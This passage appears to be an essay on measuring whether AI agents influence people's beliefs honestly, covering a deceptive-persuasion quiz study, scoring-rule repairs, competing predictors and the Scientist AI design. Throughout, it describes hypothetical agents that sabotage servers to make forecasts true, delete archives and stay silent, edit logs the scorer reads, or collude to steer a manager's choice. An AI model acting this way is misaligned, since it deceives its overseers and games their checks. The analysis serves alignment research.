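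The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. No conversation can change the answer to a trivia question. Forecasts don't strictly belong in this kind of test, because a conversation could in principle change future events, although a chat with a quiz taker is unlikely to have done so. A follow-up experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories and showed the same pattern. People who took the quiz alone got 75.3% right, compared with 83.6% after truthful persuasion and 57.8% after deceptive persuasion.

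The experiment also shows why an agent that scores well on such claims may not do well on others. Claude improved some of a person's answers and worsened others within a single quiz, because its instructions changed from question to question. An agent can usually tell whether a claim is about last night's backup or next week's uptime. If developers score only claims about backups, the agent could learn to be honest about those while being careless about claims that aren't scored.

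Evaluators might still learn something from the claims they can check. When quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later suggestions 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop when the persuader was human. This was an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that people trust an AI less after catching it arguing for a wrong answer.

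How much the repair excludes depends on what "cannot affect" means. If it means the agent could never have affected the fact, the test leaves out everything about the agent's own work, including whether it repaired the booking service. If it means only that the agent can no longer affect the fact when it reports, the test can include finished work. But the agent could then switch off a server on Tuesday, tell the surprised manager on Wednesday, and score the same 0.81 as before. Even when the agent can't change a fact, such as whether a backup finished last night, it may be able to edit the log that the scorer consults.

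### Requiring improvement by both standards

A stricter test would count influence as honest only if it improved accuracy by both standards. An agent that overloads a server to make its warning true would fail by the no-action standard, and an agent that vouches for an archive and then deletes it would fail by the actual outcome.

But it also fails two of the three basic cases, the promised backup and the averted outage. When outcomes are settled, a rise in the manager's belief can pass only if the claim is true both with and without the agent. The test therefore passes only claims whose truth the agent didn't change. The previous repair did the same, and it didn't require anyone to work out what would have happened without the agent.

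The test is a little more forgiving when it uses chances instead of settled outcomes. Suppose an agent raises the chance that a service will be up from 0.7 to 0.9, and the manager's belief rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Her expected accuracy improves by 0.36 measured against the actual chance and by 0.12 under the no-action standard, so the agent passes. If the agent had raised the chance from 0.1 to 0.9, the no-action figure would be −0.60 and it would fail, so more effective agents are still more likely to fail.

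The test does even worse as a reward. Let q be the event's chance without the agent, r its chance with the agent, and p₀ the evaluator's earlier belief. If the agent earns the lower of the two improvements, its best policy is:

- if p₀ lies outside the range from q to r, move her belief to the nearer end of that range
- if p₀ lies inside the range, leave her belief alone

Suppose the manager gives the booking service a 30% chance of being up, and the agent's repair raises the real chance from zero to 90%. Her old belief lies between the two, so the agent does best by reporting nothing. It would do better still by skipping the repair and telling her that the service will be down, which improves her accuracy by 0.09 on both standards. An agent that has deleted an archive she correctly believed existed would also do best to say nothing.

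This reward removes the incentive to steer events. It can never exceed the no-action improvement, and the agent maximizes it by leaving the world alone and reporting q. But it discourages useful work as much as sabotage. The test makes more sense as a screen than as a reward, because passing it is good evidence that the influence was harmless, but an agent may fail it just by doing its job.

### Scoring a prediction for each action

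Predicting the outcome under each available action avoids many of the confusions that a single forecast causes in medicine, but such predictions are hard to reward properly. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, explains that only the prediction for the chosen action can be checked, so the forecaster can gain more if some actions are chosen than if others are.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example by Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to the booking service. One repair has a 50% chance of working and another has a 25% chance. The manager will choose whichever the agent rates higher. If the agent reports both chances honestly, she chooses the better repair and the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it claims that the better repair has only a 20% chance and honestly reports 25% for the other, she chooses the worse repair and its expected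 loss falls to 0.1875. The agent gains by lying because the worse repair's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the manager always takes the action that looks best.

Random choice offers a way out. Suppose the manager usually takes the repair that looks better but sometimes takes the other, with known probabilities. She divides the agent's loss by the probability of the choice she made. If π is the probability of choosing an action and L is the expected loss on the prediction for it, that action contributes

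π × (L / π) = L

to the agent's expected total. The probability cancels, so the agent gains nothing by influencing her choice. In the example, honesty gives a total of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Claiming 20% for the better repair raises the total to 0.5275. These are the same weights that correct for doctors' choices when researchers evaluate predictions about transplants.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a later paper by Chen and colleagues, calls decision making strictly proper when experts have an incentive to reveal their beliefs about every action accurately. Hudson credits the group with showing that this is possible if every action, even a terrible one, has some chance of being chosen. A manager with a failing disk would sometimes have to leave it in place because that option was randomly selected. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to this,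 and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Making the bad choice very rare doesn't solve the problem, because a choice made once in 1,000 cases carries a weight of 1,000, so training needs vast amounts of data.

Random choice also doesn't restrict the agent's own actions. An agent with access to a server can reduce its loss by making the result of each choice certain. The agent that threatens to overload the server would score perfectly no matter how often the manager randomly refused its demand.

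An agent with a task may also care which action the manager takes for reasons unrelated to its forecasting score. For example, it might earn more if she approves a quick repair. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules meant to keep experts truthful when they have a stake in the decision. A designer needs to know roughly how large the stake is to cancel it out. That is hard to know for an agent whose training may have given it aims that nobody intended.

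Another option is to stop scoring beliefs. Hudson describes a design by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which the expert chooses the action and earns a share of the benefit. This works if the manager can specify and measure what she values, but if she could do that reliably, she would have much less need for a test of honest influence. The design also doesn't tell her how likely each outcome is.

### Making predictors compete

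Hudson's own proposal needs at least two predictors. Each makes a prediction for every action, and the manager chooses one. Each predictor then earns its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so the rewards always add up to zero. With two predictors and Brier loss, the first one's expected reward is

(p₂ − r)² − (p₁ − r)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two predictions for the chosen action and r is its real chance of success. The uncertainty term, r(1 − r), has disappeared because it was the same for both. That term is what gave a single forecaster a reason to make events more predictable. Now any benefit from an easier event goes equally to the rival, and all that counts is who is closer to the real chance.

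The manager also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, she believes the more favourable prediction for each action. In the earlier example, the two repairs have chances of 50% and 25%. If both predictors claim that the better repair has a 20% chance, she picks the worse one, and they earn nothing. Either predictor could then say 50% instead, get the better repair chosen and expect to earn 0.09 from its rival. Exaggeration also fails, because if one predictor claims that the worse repair has a 90% chance, the manager picks it, and a rival that says 25% expects to earn about 0.42.

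Hudson proves in general that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its own report, all of them are honest about the best action and the manager takes it. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules have this property. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

Predictors have much weaker reasons to be accurate about actions the manager doesn't take. A rival may be able to exploit a very large error, but a small one may go uncorrected. It would help if the manager sometimes chose at random. Unlike in the single-forecaster method, she can limit the random choice to actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth, so she never has to risk a disastrous one.

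The number of possible actions is less of an obstacle than it seems. The manager can split the actions into two halves, ask for predictions about each half, keep the better half and repeat. For an agent that makes 20 yes-or-no choices, this search needs only 20 comparisons.

The evidence comes from small simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson deliberately let the training process exploit each prediction's effect on the decision. Models trained without competition became very accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped growing. Models trained to compete kept improving on both counts. Competition between two different predictions from one model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, faster than taking away the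 incentive to manipulate did.

The proofs assume that every predictor knows the real chances. Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work, and it is a serious restriction once a predictor can act. Competition removes the reward for making events predictable to everyone, but it adds a reward for making them predictable only to yourself. Suppose two agents forecast whether a server will be up, and both know the chance is 90%. If one secretly switches the server off and forecasts 0%, it beats its rival by 0.81, the same amount that the actual-outcome standard would award for surprising the manager.

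Predictors might also share an aim outside the contest. If both wanted the manager to choose the worse repair, they could both understate the better one and still earn zero, the same as if both had been honest. The scheme depends on at least one of them preferring the extra 0.09 to that aim, which is less certain when both come from the same model, as they did in Hudson's simulations.

### Answering with a set

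Predictions for each action suit a manager who makes one decision. They are less useful to the startup founder in Heitzig's example, whose staff and investors all react to the same forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if issued, and Heitzig argues that a system that picks one is making a decision about the founder's future on grounds that aren't in her question.

He would have the system report a set of chances instead. Let f(C) be the chance of success after people hear the set C. An acceptable answer has to satisfy

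C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C}.

Readers may focus on only one part of an answer. The equation requires the answer to contain exactly the probabilities that the event could have if they do. The system reports the smallest set that meets this condition. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest set exists, so the system has no choice about which set to report. If the answer doesn't affect the event, the set contains a single probability, as in an ordinary forecast.

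The empty set is a "part" of every set, and it amounts to giving no answer. Every acceptable answer therefore contains 0.4, the founder's chance without a forecast. It must also contain 0.31, the chance that results from a forecast of 0.4, and so on. The smallest acceptable set covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered points up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because reactions that start from 0.4 drift down towards 0.1. Heitzig also offers a wider version that must include every self-fulfilling forecast. For the founder, it covers everything from 0.10 to 0.90.

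Requiring answers to be intervals makes them tidier if people's reactions are well behaved. In the cancellation example, where a forecast of p leads to a chance of 0.24 + 0.4p, suppose the chance is 30% when nobody hears a forecast. If staff react to a range as they would to its midpoint, the answer is "between 30% and 40%", which runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasts would reach.

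Heitzig calls the choice between the smallest set and the wider one a real modelling decision. By his formula, the founder's chance of success would be about 22% after she heard the smallest set and about 41% after the wider one. The system has no discretion, but whoever chose the rule has nearly doubled or halved her chance. This is still better than leaving the choice to the system, because people can inspect the rule beforehand.

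Sets are also hard to score for accuracy. Brier loss needs a single probability, so we can't use it to judge whether "between 10% and 90%" improved on the founder's earlier belief. Heitzig avoids this problem in training by having a network predict a single probability for each possible report, while a separate search selects the set. But we can compare a prediction with an outcome only for the report that people hear, and he leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others.

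### Separating the prediction from its release

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design divides the work in a similar way. A Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, and ordinary code, called the Scaffold, selects what to release.

The Predictor treats a released prediction as an intervention, something set from outside. People who hear a forecast of a 90% chance of failure may infer that the forecaster has found disk errors. When the Predictor considers the release of its own 90% forecast, it should revise its beliefs about what people will do next, but not about the state of the disk. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from the organisation building the system, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) put the training question roughly as follows: how likely would the event be if you gave this answer, even though you may give a different one?

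Training uses a fixed collection of data. Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor by the effects of their released answers, even by picking the version with the smallest errors after release. They can add the observed outcomes to a later version's training data, as ordinary observations.

The Scaffold looks for a fixed point. If there are several, it chooses one by explicit criteria that people can audit. If there are none, it can release the prediction that comes closest to being one. It can also withhold an answer when the Predictor estimates that releasing it would be too dangerous.

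The choice of criteria matters as much here as it did for the founder. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to prefer the safer fixed point. In the example of a bank run, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling, it would announce 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the least committal prediction about the future. If that means the most uncertain one, the system would announce a 60% chance of a run. Heitzig offers his smallest set as another rule that ignores consequences. Ignoring consequences seems a poor policy for a bank run, which almost everyone wants to avoid. It is easier to defend for an election, where people would fear a system that preferred one result.

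Bengio and colleagues try to define neutrality mathematically by requiring training to treat equally likely futures alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and forecasts between 25% and 75% are self-fulfilling. A neutral Predictor can't push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would also have to push equally towards −5. It could still push the number towards zero, since zero is its own mirror image. The requirement therefore rules out some hidden goals but not all.

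They also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small but don't estimate either. Their paper mostly sets out requirements that a system would have to meet. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to the training question remains an open problem.

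### Keeping the worker and the informant apart

| Repair | Does it remove the incentive to change the world? | Does it give true beliefs about the actual world? | Does it work for an agent with a task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only facts the agent can't affect | Yes, if it never could affect them | Only about those facts | For diagnosis, but not for results |
| Require improvement by both standards | Yes, including useful changes | Often not about what the agent changed | No |
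| Score each action, with random choice | Only for influence through the evaluator's choice | Yes, about every action | Not if the agent controls the results |
| Competing predictors | Only for influence through the evaluator's choice | Yes, about the chosen action | Not if one can act in secret |
| Set-valued answers | They remove the choice among self-fulfilling answers | Yes, but perhaps too vague to use | Not designed for it |
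| Scientist AI | It removes the reward for doing so | Yes, if the Predictor is accurate | Only as a separate adviser |

The last four repairs work best when the system making predictions can't do anything else. A company could therefore use one agent to maintain the servers and a separate predictor to tell the manager what to expect. The Scientist AI design suits this arrangement because its data distinguish facts from claims made by people or machines. If the agent claims that an archive is intact, the predictor records only that the agent made the claim, and weighs it against the logs.

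This arrangement could have warned the manager about the deleted archive, provided that the agent couldn't also edit the logs. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover it, though, because their argument excludes agents built around the Predictor and groups of interacting Predictors. The accuracy of the manager's beliefs about Friday also no longer shows whether the agent was honest with her, since her beliefs may be accurate because the predictor detected the agent's deception.
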